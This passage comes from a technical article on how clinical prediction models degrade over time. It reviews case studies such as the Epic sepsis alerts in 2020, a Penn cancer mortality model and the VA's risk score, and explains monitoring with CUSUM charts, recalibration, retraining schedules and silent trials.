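β* = argmin over β of the maximum, for *b* in C, of the error of β if *b* were true

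This resembles GroupDRO, but step 2 excludes futures that are very different from the present. An approximation around the current model lets step 3 be calculated directly. The hospital needs only the old coefficients, so it does not have to keep or share old patient records.

Xiong and colleagues tested ADAPT on suicide risk among mental health patients at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston. The models used 103 features and demographic data from the year before a randomly chosen visit to predict whether the patient would attempt suicide in the year after it. The researchers first grouped ICD-9 and ICD-10 codes into broad diagnoses, which removed much of the effect of the 2015 switch between them for every model they compared. They also applied the Boston models, without refitting, to patients at Duke University's hospitals.

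| Model (average AUROC) | Boston, tested in the training year | Boston, older models tested on 2020 | Duke, older models tested on 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 0.815 | 0.881 | 0.800 |
| All years pooled | 0.800 | 0.846 | 0.771 |
| TransGLM (shrinks the current model towards similar past ones) | 0.794 | 0.850 | 0.770 |
| Current year only | 0.763 | 0.829 | 0.758 |
| Maximin (worst case over all past years) | 0.730 | 0.808 | 0.730 |

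In Boston, ADAPT beat the pooled model by 0.015 when there was no time gap between training and testing, and by 0.035 when older models predicted outcomes in 2020. So roughly two-fifths of its advantage in 2020 was present without a time gap, and the rest came from its performance declining more slowly. This split is approximate because the 0.015 is an average over many test years, while the 0.035 is from 2020 alone.

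Xiong and colleagues also measured ageing by comparing each model with one trained on data from the test year and calculating the share of its advantage over guessing that it had lost. After two years in Boston, ADAPT had lost 2.6% and the pooled model 5.1%. After eight years the losses were 7.7% and 12.1%, and above 17% for TransGLM and for the model trained on a single year. Maximin had the smallest loss over eight years, 5.2%, but it performed worst at every model age.

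The study by Xiong and colleagues is the best evidence so far that a training method can slow a clinical model's decline, although it covers only one outcome and models whose inputs were already grouped by meaning. They measured only how well the models ranked patients. They kept all the suicide attempts but only 20 other patients for each, so the raw probabilities would be far too high without recalibration. They also acknowledge that the method assumes future changes will resemble past ones, and that something like a new pandemic would need other measures. The same limit applies to a new coding system if nobody translates the codes, because the old coefficients that the method combines don't cover codes that did not yet exist.

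## Hospital models in use when patients or practice changed

The research models described so far did not affect the care of Beth Israel patients. Once staff act on a model, it matters whether they notice when its predictions get worse. Their responses to its warnings can also change the records used to train the next version.

### The Epic sepsis model in spring 2020

Epic's sepsis model scores hospital patients for the risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. The University of Michigan stopped the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported getting too many. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) attribute the excess alerts to a change in the relationship between fever and sepsis. One of them chaired the hospital committee that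 decided to stop the alerts.

Suppose 30 of 100 feverish patients have bacterial sepsis. Another 100 feverish patients then arrive with COVID-19, 5 of whom also have bacterial sepsis. The share with sepsis falls to 35 in 200, or 17.5%, but a model trained only on the first group would still predict a 30% risk of sepsis for a patient with fever.

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's. They counted at most one alert per patient per day.

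| | Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Part of the rise in the last row occurred because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so they had fewer patients who were unlikely to trigger an alert. But even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have triggered one, their absence would have raised the share only to 14%. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from patients who were sicker or had COVID-19.

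Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts were correct, so we don't know how much accuracy the model lost. Patients with severe COVID-19 may well be dangerously ill, so an alert for one of them could be correct but still useless, because hospitals had designed their response to sepsis alerts around bacterial infection.

Switching the alerts off also meant losing any correct warnings about bacterial sepsis. That loss may have been small, since independent evaluations had found that this version of the model performed poorly, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Epic's second version, released in November 2022, is trained on each hospital's own patients, whereas the first had fixed coefficients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four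 health systems and found AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92, but also many false alarms. Local training helps with differences between hospitals, but it can't prepare a model for a disease that appears after training ends.

### A cancer model and the missing blood tests

Since January 2019 the University of Pennsylvania's cancer clinics have used a model that predicts whether an outpatient will die within 180 days. When the predicted risk is 10% or more, the system prompts the doctor to talk with the patient about treatment and end-of-life wishes. Parikh, Zhang and colleagues examined 237,336 visits from 2019 and 2020 in *Performance Drift in a Mortality Prediction Algorithm during the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic* (2022).

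Before the pandemic, the model flagged 58.8% of the patients who died within 180 days. From June to December 2020, it flagged 42.3%. These figures use each patient's first visit in the period. With a randomly chosen visit instead, the share also fell, from 71.5% to 59.8%.

Overall mortality was about the same in both periods, but the average predicted risk fell from 13.2% to 11.0%. Parikh and colleagues suspect that missing blood tests and the move to telephone and video visits caused the drop. In late 2020, patients with no recent blood test had an average predicted risk of 1.5%, against 14.0% for the rest. Before the pandemic, a missing test probably meant that the doctor saw no need for one. In 2020 it could also mean that a sick patient was staying at home, and the model could not distinguish the two cases.

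Missing tests explain only part of the fall. The share of visits without a recent test rose from 17.7% to 24.1%. If visits with and without a recent test had the same average risks before the pandemic as during it, that rise would have lowered the overall average by 0.8 points (6.4% of the 12.5-point difference between the two groups), about a third of the 2.2-point fall. Remote visits, which had slightly lower scores than in-person visits, explain at most another 0.2 points. More than half of the fall remains unexplained. Parikh and colleagues acknowledge that the patients may have differed in ways they did not measure, such as how far the cancer had spread.

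The journal version, *Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer* (2022), reports that calibration and overall discrimination did not markedly decline. A hospital that tracked only the AUROC could therefore have missed the problem. If scores fall but patients keep the same ranking, the AUROC does not change, but the lower scores prompt fewer conversations.

A routine check found the decline, according to KFF Health News' *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money*. Parikh told the outlet that the model had failed hundreds of times to prompt a conversation. The article reports a decline of 7 percentage points, while the preprint reports 16.5. The smaller number may come from the share of visits flagged as high-risk, which fell by 6.8 points. That share measures how often the model prompted doctors, not how well it predicted deaths.

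Parikh and colleagues recommended retraining but do not report that the hospital did it. By the end of 2020 the scores were returning to normal, presumably because routine care had resumed, so a model retrained on that summer's records might have fit a pattern that was disappearing. *Prospective Comparison of Medical Oncologists and a Machine Learning Model* reports a similar dip in another cancer mortality model, whose AUROC fell in late spring 2020 and rose again in the summer.

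### Heart surgery scores in Britain

EuroSCORE estimates the risk that a patient will die in hospital after heart surgery. Its developers built the original model on data from 19,030 patients from eight countries who had operations in the last months of 1995 (Dong, Sinha and colleagues, 2024, *Authors' Response to Peer Reviews*). *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* cites results from 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland, where EuroSCORE increasingly overestimated deaths. In 2001, the average predicted risk was 5.6% and 4.1% of patients died. By 2011, the average predicted risk had risen to 7.6% while the death rate had fallen to 2.8%, so the ratio of observed to expected deaths fell from 0.73 to 0.37.

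The developers responded with a new score, EuroSCORE II, in 2011. *Performance Drift in Machine Learning Models for Cardiac Surgery Risk Prediction* (Dong, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) evaluated it using 227,087 British operations from 2012 to March 2019, 2.76% of which ended in death. The team trained five new models on the 2012–2016 operations, using the same inputs as EuroSCORE II, and tested all six models on the later operations. Every model got worse over the test years, and EuroSCORE II performed worst throughout. The sharpest drops came in late 2017, mid-2018 and the winter of 2018–2019, when the mix of patients and the importance of individual inputs also changed abruptly.

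It is hard to judge how much worse the models got, because the main measure averages five scores, including AUROC, calibration and F1. A peer reviewer objected that these scores measure different things and that their average has no clear meaning. F1 also falls when deaths become rarer, even if the model ranks patients equally well. Dong and colleagues replied that a single number makes it easier to rank models when one does better on some scores and worse on others.

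Dong and colleagues' very small p-values probably overstate the certainty of the decline, because their confidence intervals are too narrow. *Comparison of machine learning techniques in prediction of mortality following cardiac surgery*, which uses the same operations, has equally narrow intervals, with a 95% interval for gradient boosting's AUROC of 0.834 to 0.834. With roughly 1,900 deaths in the test years, the real uncertainty is about 0.01 either way.

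EuroSCORE II, which dates from 2011, did nearly as well in the later years as gradient boosting trained on data up to 2016, with an AUROC of 0.82 against 0.83. The newer models were not significantly better calibrated. Dong and colleagues treated most missing entries as "no risk factor", so patients would seem healthier if hospitals filled in the national registry less completely.

### A veterans' risk score over five years

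*Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) followed a model for longer than the American studies above. The Veterans Health Administration (VA), which runs the American veterans' hospitals, uses a score called Care Assessment Needs to estimate patients' risk of going into hospital or dying within 90 days. It scores more than five million primary-care patients, and its staff use the scores to direct extra care. The developers trained the model on 2016 records, and the VA put it into use in January 2019. Kolla and colleagues took each veteran's last score of the year and checked the outcome the following March. The table treats the tenth of veterans with the highest scores as flagged.

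| Year of score | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In hospital or dead within 90 days | 3.8% | 3.9% | 3.9% | 3.1% | 3.0% |
| Average predicted risk | 3.7% | 3.8% | 3.9% | 3.9% | 3.7% |
| Share of flagged veterans with the outcome | 18.3% | 18.7% | 18.4% | 15.7% | 14.3% |
| Share of veterans with the outcome who were flagged | 48% | 48% | 47% | 50% | 48% |

Kolla and colleagues emphasise the four-point fall in positive predictive value (third row), which meant about 18,000 more false alarms. The AUROC stayed stable. Because the score always flags a tenth of veterans, positive predictive value is roughly sensitivity (fourth row) times the outcome rate (first row), divided by 0.10. Sensitivity held steady at 48%, so the drop in the outcome rate alone lowers positive predictive value from 18% to just over 14%. Nearly all of the decline therefore comes from the outcome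 becoming rarer, and a retrained model that ranked veterans equally well would show it too. The decline was just as large when Kolla and colleagues removed the inputs that had changed most. The predicted probabilities did become too high, because their average barely moved while the outcome rate fell, and the observed-to-expected ratio dropped from about 1 to 0.8.

They link the decline to the pandemic, but the dates fit poorly. Most of the fall in the outcome rate had already happened among veterans scored at the end of 2019, whose 90 days ran to the end of March 2020. Fewer than three of those thirteen weeks came after the United States declared a national emergency on 13 March, so hospital admissions would have had to stop almost completely to cut the rate by a fifth. Perhaps more veterans were going to hospitals outside the VA, or the VA had changed how it recorded admissions. Either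 change would lower the recorded rate even if veterans' health had not improved.

The false alarms also distorted a VA quality measure, the share of high-risk veterans who see a palliative care team. That share hardly changed, from 2.9% in 2018 to 2.8% in 2020, but among the veterans who had such a visit, the share who neither went into hospital nor died within the 90 days rose from 61% to 69%. In HMP Global Learning Network's *Ensuring Accuracy in Clinical AI*, Parikh, who also worked on this study, warned that policymakers could take such a steady figure to mean that care had not changed. Nobody caught the decline while it was happening, and the analysis began in 2023. The VA has a newer version of the score, but Kolla and colleagues do not connect it to these results.

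Research models for veterans' surgery give a rough idea of how often a readmission model needs recalibration. Davis and colleagues used software that recalibrated their models whenever calibration deteriorated, which happened six times for the readmission model and twice for the mortality model between 2014 and 2023. Readmission may have drifted more, since its rate fell from 9.3% to 7.3% while the death rate stayed near 1%. But readmissions were also eight times as common as deaths, which makes small errors easier to detect.

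Cabanillas Silva and colleagues (2024) found no significant change over the years in the AUROC of the clinical risk models they studied and no surge of alerts during the pandemic, but the calibration of some models had shifted.

### When a model prevents the deaths it predicts

In all four cases, the changes came from outside the model, but a successful model can also change the outcomes it predicts. In a hypothetical hospital, 1,000 patients arrive each year, and 100 of them have a warning sign in their first blood test. Without extra attention, 30% of those 100 die, as do 2% of the other 900. A model learns both risks and alerts staff when a patient's risk is 15% or more. Staff respond to every alert, and the death rate among patients with the sign falls to 10%, which reduces total deaths from 48 a year to 28.

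The model now appears to be failing. It predicted 48 deaths and 28 occurred, a ratio of 0.58. Its AUROC has fallen from 0.78 to 0.63 because many of the patients it ranked highest survived. If the hospital retrains on that year's records, the new model gives patients with the sign a 10% risk, which is below the threshold, so the alerts stop. If staff then go back to their old routine, 48 patients die the next year. Retraining on the records from that next year would bring the alerts back.

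Keeping the older records only delays this. If the hospital starts with one year of records from before the model and adds each new year to them, the estimated risk for patients with the sign falls to 20% after one year, 16.7% after two, 15% after three and 14% after four, when the alerts stop.

The retrained model's 10% is the correct risk for a patient whom staff will attend to. The hospital needs to know the risk without that attention, but the latest records contain no patients who went without it. If a new drug had prevented the same deaths, the records would look the same, but retraining would be right because doctors would give the drug with or without an alert.

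Finlayson and colleagues list statins among the causes of drift in heart-risk models and recommend retraining on data collected after statins came into use. But doctors often prescribe statins because a patient's heart-risk score is high, so a model retrained this way could rate those patients as low-risk.

Feedback was probably weak in the VA's case. If palliative care kept a flagged veteran out of hospital, the flag would count as a false alarm, but palliative care visits were rare. Veterans who had a visit and no bad outcome made up 1.8% of all flagged veterans in 2018 and 1.9% in 2020. This change is far too small to explain the four-point decline. Other programmes that use the score could have had more effect.

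### Two remedies and their costs

Hospitals could record what staff did after each alert and include that information in the model's training data. Suppose staff in the invented hospital respond to only 80 of the 100 alerts. If chance decides which 20 they miss, 6 of those 20 patients die, as do 8 of the other 80. A model trained without the responses estimates a 14% risk and stops issuing the alerts. A model trained with them correctly estimates the risk as 30% without a response and 10% with one.

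Nurses skip the patients who look well, so chance doesn't decide who gets a response. Suppose the 20 skipped patients had a 10% risk of death, and the other 80 would have had a 35% risk without a response. The response again cuts deaths by two-thirds, so about 9 of the 80 die (12%), compared with 2 of the 20 (10%). In the records, responding to an alert now appears slightly harmful, and the model learns that patients with the sign are fairly safe if left alone. It could correct for this only if the records showed what the nurses saw. Much of the response also goes unrecorded, such as a nurse checking on a patient more often.

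Withholding some alerts at random solves that problem, because the patients without an alert are then similar to those with one. But if the hospital withholds one alert in ten, 10 patients a year get none, and 3 of them die instead of 1. After five years the hospital has only 50 such patients, and its estimate of their 30% risk of death is still uncertain by about 13 points either way.

Withholding alerts is easier to justify when nobody knows whether they help. Wong and colleagues note that sepsis warning systems had not been shown to improve patients' outcomes reliably, and a hospital that withheld alerts under that uncertainty would be running an ordinary trial. But if the alerts do nothing, they create no feedback to correct. Feedback is strong only when alerts save lives, which is when withholding them is hardest to defend. A hospital could limit the harm by withholding alerts only for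 patients just above the threshold, but it would then learn nothing new about those at greatest risk.

Finlayson and colleagues suggest that hospitals first run a new model silently, without showing its output to clinicians, to test it locally. This also provides records of patients whose care the model did not affect, without taking away an alert that staff already rely on. These records become outdated over time, and after a new treatment arrives, the hospital could collect new ones only by hiding the alerts again.

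## Monitoring, recalibrating and retraining a model in use

A hospital can check a model's inputs on the day they enter the record, but it has to wait for the outcomes. The inputs are weaker evidence of whether the model still works, because they can change without making its predictions wrong, and the predictions can go wrong even if the inputs stay the same.

### What a hospital can watch, and how soon

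| What staff watch | When they have it | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | At once | New codes, missing fields, tests that doctors stop ordering | A better treatment for patients whose records look the same |
| Predicted risks and number of alerts | At once | Input changes large enough to move the scores | The same |
| Deaths in hospital | When patients leave | Risks that are too high or too low overall | Errors that cancel out between patient groups |
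| Returns within fifteen days | Fifteen days after discharge | The same, for readmission | Returns to other hospitals and deaths at home |

The simplest input check is a daily count of codes the model does not recognise. For a model trained at Beth Israel on 2008–2013, that count would have jumped within days of the switch to ICD-10. Fernández-Narro and colleagues propose comparing whole distributions of inputs as an early warning, which requires neither outcomes nor a trained model. However, they found the break around 2014 using all twelve years of data, and a hospital would have to recognise it after a month or two.

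An alarm that a model's inputs have changed does not show whether the model has got worse. Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool*, ran a model in Amsterdam that predicts which emergency patients have bacteria in their blood. Over a year, the share of these patients whom doctors admitted to hospital fell below its expected range, but the model's scores stayed within theirs. In Perth, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, trained a classifier to tell later visits to a children's emergency department from the earliest ones. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99 for visits from 2022 on, and in this case the admission model did get worse.

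Monitoring only the model's inputs would have missed the effect of dexamethasone, which changed how many COVID-19 patients died but not their records on arrival. To shorten the wait for outcomes, Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, suggest also tracking an earlier outcome, such as five-day survival for a model that predicts thirty-day survival. A hospital could count readmissions within five days and get a first indication of a problem ten days sooner.

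Staff should count deaths by month of discharge, because if they group patients by month of admission and check at the end of the month, the patients still in hospital have no outcome yet, and they are often the sickest.

### A month with 60 deaths instead of 80

Suppose a model predicts 80 deaths among a month's 2,000 admissions, and 60 occur. The observed-to-expected ratio is 0.75. Under a Poisson assumption, which treats deaths as independent rare events, the monthly count has a standard deviation of √80, or about 8.9, so the shortfall of 20 is about 2.2 standard deviations. If the model is right, 60 or fewer deaths would occur in about 1.2% of such months.

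The hospital should first check the data, because the same ratio would appear if a software change lost some death records or if doctors began sending more dying patients to hospice.

If the data are sound, the simplest repair lowers every patient's log-odds by the same amount. The model predicted an average risk of 4% and 3% of patients died, so the shift is

log(0.03/0.97) − log(0.04/0.96) = −3.48 + 3.18 = −0.30.

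This multiplies every patient's odds by 0.74. A patient with a 20% risk has odds of 0.25, which fall to 0.186, a risk of about 16%. A patient with a 2% risk moves to 1.5%.

The calculation treats all patients as if they had similar risks. If 100 of the 2,000 patients had a 42% risk and the rest 2%, the model would still predict 80 deaths, but lowering the total to 60 would take a shift of −0.37. The patient at 20% would then move to 15%. Software finds the exact shift by fitting a logistic regression that keeps each patient's old log-odds and estimates only a constant to add to them.

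Sampling error matters more than this approximation. Sixty deaths are compatible with a true ratio from 0.57 to 0.97, which would put the corrected risk between 12% and 19% for the patient whose predicted risk was 20%. If the next two months are the same, the hospital will have 180 deaths over the three months against an expected 240, a gap of 3.9 standard deviations, and the range for the ratio will narrow to 0.64–0.87.

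### When one shift is enough

Adding the same shift to every patient's predicted log-odds is the right correction if all patients' odds have changed by about the same factor, as in label shift or a general improvement in care. If the predicted risks are also too spread out or too close together, the hospital has to rescale the log-odds too. Platt scaling, which Uddin and colleagues used, does both by multiplying each patient's log-odds by a slope *b* and adding a shift *a*.

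*Perioperative risk scores* gives an example of a model whose predictions are too extreme. The model predicts a risk near 100% for a group in which 75% of patients have the outcome, and near 0% for a group in which 25% do. A slope *b* below 1 moves both predictions towards the middle.

The dexamethasone example shows how much fitting the slope can help. Multiplying every risk by 0.86 corrected the predicted total number of deaths but left ventilated patients with a predicted risk of 36%, although 29% of them died. Fitting both *a* and *b* gives a slope of about 0.64 and lowers their predicted risk to 31%. The predicted risk is then 22% for patients on oxygen, of whom 23% died, and 15% for patients with no breathing support, of whom 14% died.

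Neither adjustment changes the order in which the model ranks patients, so neither can correct a ranking that has become wrong. According to *Learning from drops*, a paper on cancer prediction, developers should re-estimate the effects of some or all inputs when their link to the outcome has changed substantially. A hospital can check for such a change by computing the observed-to-expected ratio within patient groups after recalibration. If the ratio is still 0.7 in one large group and 1.1 in another, the inputs that separate those groups need new weights. Feng and colleagues describe an intermediate step, in which the hospital fits a small model to the old prediction and the few inputs most likely to have changed.

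A hospital should fix broken inputs before refitting the model. For example, if the software drops ICD-10 codes, the hospital should translate them, because a refitted model would only learn to predict without them.

### Control charts and false alarms

A hospital that expects 80 deaths a month will sometimes see a much higher or lower number by chance. Even if the model is perfect, the count will be at least 20 above or below 80 in about 3% of months. The chance of at least one such month in a year is about 30%.

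Control charts, which factories developed to watch production, set limits for this normal variation. Some charts judge each month separately. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart instead adds up the evidence over time, so that it can detect a small change that persists. To look for a ratio of 0.75, the hospital computes a score *W* for each month from the observed deaths *O* and the expected deaths *E*, and keeps a running total *S*:

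*W* = *O* × log(0.75) + 0.25 × *E*

new *S* = the larger of 0 and (old *S* + *W*)

*W* is the log-likelihood ratio for the month's deaths, comparing a true ratio of observed to expected deaths of 0.75 with a ratio of 1. With 80 expected deaths, a month with 60 deaths adds 2.7 to the running total and a month with 80 subtracts 3.0. The total never falls below zero, so a long period of accurate predictions cannot hide a later change.

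Suppose the chart raises an alarm when *S* passes 4. One month with 60 deaths does not trigger it, but two in a row do. Four months with 66 deaths each also trigger it, although 66 deaths is only 1.6 standard deviations below expectation for a month. If nothing has changed, false alarms will be at least e⁴, or about 55, months apart on average. Lowering the limit to 2 would catch real changes sooner but reduce this guaranteed minimum average to about seven months. A second chart is needed to detect ratios above 1.

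Charts can also track calibration directly. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) proposes a CUSUM chart that estimates when a model's probabilities stopped matching the outcomes. *A grouped calibration test for logistic regression* (2026) describes a test that sorts patients into fixed risk groups, keeps a few running totals for each group, and resets them every month or quarter. In simulations, the test detected a calibration slope of 0.8 in 99% of runs after 2,000 patients. How quickly a hospital could detect miscalibration would depend on its number of deaths, and 2,000 patients at a 4% risk would include only about 80.

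Each alarm takes work to investigate. Since 2007, a team at Imperial College London has run CUSUM charts of deaths in English hospitals, one for each of 122 diagnoses and procedures. Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues (2018) report in *National hospital mortality surveillance system* that the team set each chart to have a 0.1% chance of a false alarm in a year. With 154 hospital trusts, that still allows up to 19 false alarms a year, compared with about 90 alarms in all.

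The Care Quality Commission, the national regulator, pursued 154 of the 204 alerts that Cecil and colleagues examined from 2011 to 2013. Staff reviewed 3,856 sets of patient notes, and investigations that included such a review typically took a year. Hospitals found care they could improve in 69% of the cases, but thought it might have affected patients' outcomes in only 25%. Half of the cases involved coding problems. These charts monitored hospitals, but a chart that monitors a model compares the same two numbers, so a hospital should expect a similar mixture of causes. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring* also advises checking the accuracy of the data first.

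Monitoring many inputs separately produces more false alarms. If a hospital charted each of the 61 features in Fernández-Narro and colleagues' models, with a 5% false-alarm rate per chart, it should expect about three false alarms even if nothing had changed. Wide limits, on the other hand, can hide real changes. In the Amsterdam study, the monthly AUROC ranged from 0.68 to 0.86 without leaving its limits, which were wide because each month had only about 250 visits and 34 positive cultures. A real loss of several points could have gone unnoticed. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of reviews, finds that experts widely recommend monitoring but rarely specify which thresholds should trigger action, how often to check, or who is responsible.

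### All past data or a recent window

Zhou and colleagues compared logistic regressions retrained on all past records with ones retrained on only the last four years. On MIMIC-IV, the models trained on recent records did as well or slightly better when new, but those trained on all past records did better as both aged. This advantage disappeared when the researchers cut the full history to the same number of patients as the four-year window, so it probably came from having more patients. MIMIC-IV gives dates only as three-year ranges, so the window's boundaries were imprecise.

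Training only on a recent window of data worked best on one dataset, American COVID-19 hospital cases from 2020 to 2022. The dataset had 941,140 patients and few inputs, so even a short window held enough data, and the disease was changing quickly. This approach did badly on American lung cancer records because registries added a set of fields in 1988 and removed it in 2003. Models trained only on the years between relied on those fields and failed once they were removed, whereas models also trained on older records could predict without them.

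Recent data are more useful for retraining after a permanent change in how data are recorded. This is why yearly retraining on all past records helped Nestor and colleagues' models so little after the 2008 change of record system.

Training on more recent data only modestly improved predictions of intensive-care mortality in Hong Kong. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* reports models that were each trained on one year of data from 2008 to 2017 and tested on data from 2018. The AUROC was 0.852 for the 2008 model, 0.878 for the 2017 model and 0.881 for the 2013 model, the highest.

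Calibration is usually the stronger reason to retrain. Williams and colleagues simulated using the Perth model for five years. The model adds up children's risks to forecast how many beds the hospital will need each day. They measured the average daily error in beds. A typical day had about 38 admissions.

| Retraining | Average AUROC | Average error in beds |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 0.843 | 2.6 |
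| Monthly | 0.844 | 2.7 |
| Yearly | 0.837 | 4.1 |
| Every three years | 0.843 | 5.9 |
| Never | 0.822 | 7.7 |

Retraining every three years gave the same AUROC as retraining every week, but more than twice the error in the predicted number of beds. Monthly retraining was about as good as weekly, and the researchers recommend retraining at least monthly. However, their hospital had about 1,150 admissions a month to train on, and each outcome was known soon after the prediction. Beth Israel had 6,970 deaths between 2008 and 2019, or about 48 a month.

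### Recalibrating against refitting

With so few outcomes, a full refit can make a model worse. Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021), in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, tested this with a model that predicts death within a year of lung transplant in the United States. They built it on patients from 2007–2009 and updated it every quarter from 2010 to 2015, with about 456 patients and 60 deaths in each quarter. The table compares updates using only the latest quarter with updates using the latest eight.

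| Update | AUROC, one quarter | Calibration slope, one quarter | AUROC, eight quarters | Calibration slope, eight quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.603 | 0.79 | 0.603 | 0.79 |
| Shift only | 0.605 | 0.76 | 0.608 | 0.80 |
| Shift and slope | 0.601 | 0.77 | 0.607 | 0.92 |
| Full refit | 0.570 | 0.02 | 0.602 | 0.76 |

The refit estimated 15 parameters from only 60 deaths. Its predictions became so extreme that differences between them corresponded to almost no difference in actual risk, which is why the calibration slope was 0.02. With eight quarters of data, the refit performed nearly as well as recalibration, but it never performed better.

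Schnellinger and colleagues also found that frequent updates worked better than rare ones, but their simulation exaggerates the benefit. They updated the model with one quarter's one-year outcomes and applied it to the next quarter's patients, whereas a real transplant programme would have had to wait a year for those outcomes. Their comparison between recalibration and refitting is more reliable, because every method had the same early access to outcomes.

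In *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, Levy, Coppa and colleagues (2022) reached a similar result with far more deaths, using a model that predicted 28-day survival in COVID-19 patients in New York. Without updates, the model was off by 11.9 percentage points on average among 25,677 later patients, though its AUROC fell only from 0.772 to 0.758. They checked the model on the latest 2,000 patients after every 500 new ones and updated it whenever the average error exceeded 3 points. Updating only the shift cut the error to 2.1 points, updating the shift and slope cut it to 1.6, and refitting the weights for all the inputs cut it to 1.4. None of these updates improved the AUROC.

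Simple updates are not always better. *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* compared methods for predicting COVID-19 deaths and found that none was best in every period. The refitted model ranked patients slightly better than the unchanged model in one period and worse in the next. In the last period, the unchanged model had the best calibration intercept.

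A hospital can also update a model only when a statistical test shows that it needs updating. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* summarises an experiment in which Davis and colleagues used this approach on a model of kidney injury after a heart procedure. Their software retrained the model once and recalibrated it twice in six years, and this approach gave the best calibration. Some developers prefer a fixed schedule. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* notes that the makers of QRISK, a British score for heart attack and stroke, update it every year.

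### How an update can cause new errors

An updated model can be better on average and still make mistakes that the old one did not. Ötles, Denton and Wiens (2023), in *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility*, measure this with pairs of patients, one who had the outcome and one who did not:

compatibility = pairs that both models rank correctly ÷ pairs that the old model ranks correctly

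In one illustration, the old model ranks 26 of 30 pairs correctly and the new model ranks 28 correctly. But the new model gets one of the old model's 26 correct pairs wrong, so compatibility is 25/26, or 0.96.

The AUROCs alone are a poor guide to compatibility, the share of pairs ranked correctly by the old model that the new one also ranks correctly. If the old model's AUROC is *A* and the new one's is *B*, compatibility can be as low as (*A* + *B* − 1) / *A*. An update that raises the AUROC from 0.80 to 0.82 could in principle misrank 22% of the pairs that the old model ranked correctly. Doctors who had learned when to trust the old model could then trust the new one in the wrong cases.

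Ötles and colleagues added a penalty for such reversals when training mortality models on MIMIC-III. This raised compatibility by 0.019 compared with the usual way of choosing an update, without a significant loss of AUROC. Recalibration with a positive slope causes no reversals because it keeps every pair of patients in the same order.

Recalibration changes which patients cross a fixed threshold. Suppose staff call a doctor whenever the displayed risk reaches 20%. After the shift of −0.30 in log-odds, a patient whom the old model put at 25% is shown at 20%, and patients who used to score between 20% and 25% no longer trigger a call. This is correct if the hospital chose 20% as the true risk that justifies a call. If it chose 20% to keep the number of calls manageable, it should lower the threshold to about 16%. The hospital also needs to tell clinicians about the change, because a doctor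 who remembers last year's "20%" patients will otherwise underestimate the risk of this year's.

An update can also improve average performance while serving some patients poorly. Feng and colleagues warn that many continual updating methods guarantee better performance only on average over several years, not for every patient group or in every month.

### Silent trials

Finlayson and colleagues suggest that hospitals run a model on current patients without showing clinicians its output, which researchers call a silent trial. Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, tested a model in Toronto that uses ultrasound images to predict whether an infant's swollen kidney will need surgery. Its AUROC was 0.90 on held-out images from the original data but 0.50, no better than guessing, in the silent trial.

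The team first suspected a change in the patients, because the new infants were younger and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side. Adding age and side to the model raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The main cause was that the training images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Once the team converted the new images to JPEG, a model using images alone reached an AUROC of 0.84 without any new training data. Recalibration could not have fixed this, because shifting the predicted risks does not improve a ranking that is no better than chance.

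Smaller losses in performance are common. The developers of *DEPLOYR*, a system for running models inside hospital record software, silently tested 12 models that predict laboratory results. The models' AUROCs were generally several points lower than on past data. One likely reason is that some data in the research database were not available when the live models needed them.

A silent trial can also show that the outcome rate differs from the rate in earlier data. In *An artificial intelligence system for predicting the deterioration of COVID-19 patients*, 10.1% of 375 chest X-rays in the silent period came before a deterioration, versus 20.3% in the earlier test data. A model calibrated to the earlier rate would have predicted deterioration after about 76 of the 375 X-rays, but it followed 38. Hospitals can also use the silent period to count how many alerts staff would have received, as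 *Generating Real-World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* recommends.

There is no standard length for a silent trial, and *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, finds that methods vary widely. The number of outcomes gives a rough guide. With 80 expected deaths a month, one month of data gives the observed-to-expected ratio to within about 22% either way, and six months to within about 9%. The length-of-stay model in *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* ran silently for six months but covered only 1,052 admissions.

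An update can be tested the same way. The hospital runs the new version silently beside the old one and compares their predictions for the same patients, bearing in mind that the old model's alerts may have changed some of the outcomes. Meanwhile, staff continue to act on the old model's risk estimates. If these are badly off and the rules allow it, the hospital can apply a simple shift to them immediately while it tests the refitted model silently.

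## What regulators require when a medical model changes

A hospital may not be free to correct a mortality model that predicts too many deaths, depending on the country, who made the model and whether the law counts it as a medical device. In the United States, many readmission scores probably fall outside device law. A separate federal rule requires vendors to disclose how they validated such scores, but it ends on 28 December 2026.

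### Locked models and ageing models

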